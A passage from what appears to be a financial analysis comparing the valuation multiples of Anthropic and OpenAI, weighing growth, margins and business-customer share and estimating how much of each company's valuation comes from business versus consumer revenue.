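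The possible causes are also hard to separate. In December, Anthropic had faster growth, better margins and more business customers than OpenAI, and any of the three could explain its higher multiple. Isolating the effect of each would require comparing many companies with different combinations of the three. Adding the other companies PitchBook compared in June doesn't help much. Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, had a multiple of 25, while Elon Musk's xAI had 78 on revenue of only $3.2 billion.

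Growth is the best of the three explanations, mainly because it affects value most and recent multiples roughly follow it. But much of the evidence also fits Damodaran's view that investors are pricing these companies rather than valuing them. They seem to apply a multiple of around 20 to any leading AI company's run rate and adjust it for market sentiment.

If a dollar of revenue earns about the same multiple whoever pays it, business spending adds to a company's valuation in proportion to its share of revenue. Large accounts supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, so they would account for about $1.1 trillion of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company in the share sale. On the same assumption, businesses would account for about $820 billion of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, and consumers for the other $430 billion.
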